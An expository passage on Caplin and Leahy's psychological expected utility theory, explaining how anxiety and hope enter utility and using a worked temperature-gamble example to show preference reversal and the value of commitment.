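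In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy were more specific about why people care. They also assigned utility to feelings such as anxiety and hope. These feelings depend on what the agent believes about the future, so "15 °C after a night of not knowing" becomes an ordinary outcome made up of a state of mind tonight and a temperature tomorrow. An anxious person may then pay for useless information, while a hopeful one may refuse information even if it is free. Good's argument doesn't apply to the hopeful person, because learning bad news tonight would spoil an evening of hope. One of their applications is to investors, who may demand higher returns on shares because holding shares makes them anxious.

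Anticipation can also make people change their minds. Suppose Ada can have 15 °C for certain, with utility 0.7, or a gamble with a 75% chance of 20 °C and a 25% chance of 10 °C, with utility 0.75. The gamble will be drawn tomorrow morning, and a night of uncertainty would lower her utility by 0.1. Tonight she prefers the certain 15 °C, because the anxiety reduces the gamble's utility to 0.65. Tomorrow, just before the draw, the anxiety will no longer affect her choice, so she will prefer the gamble. If she expects to switch, she will be anxious tonight anyway, so she is better off committing irreversibly to 15 °C this evening.
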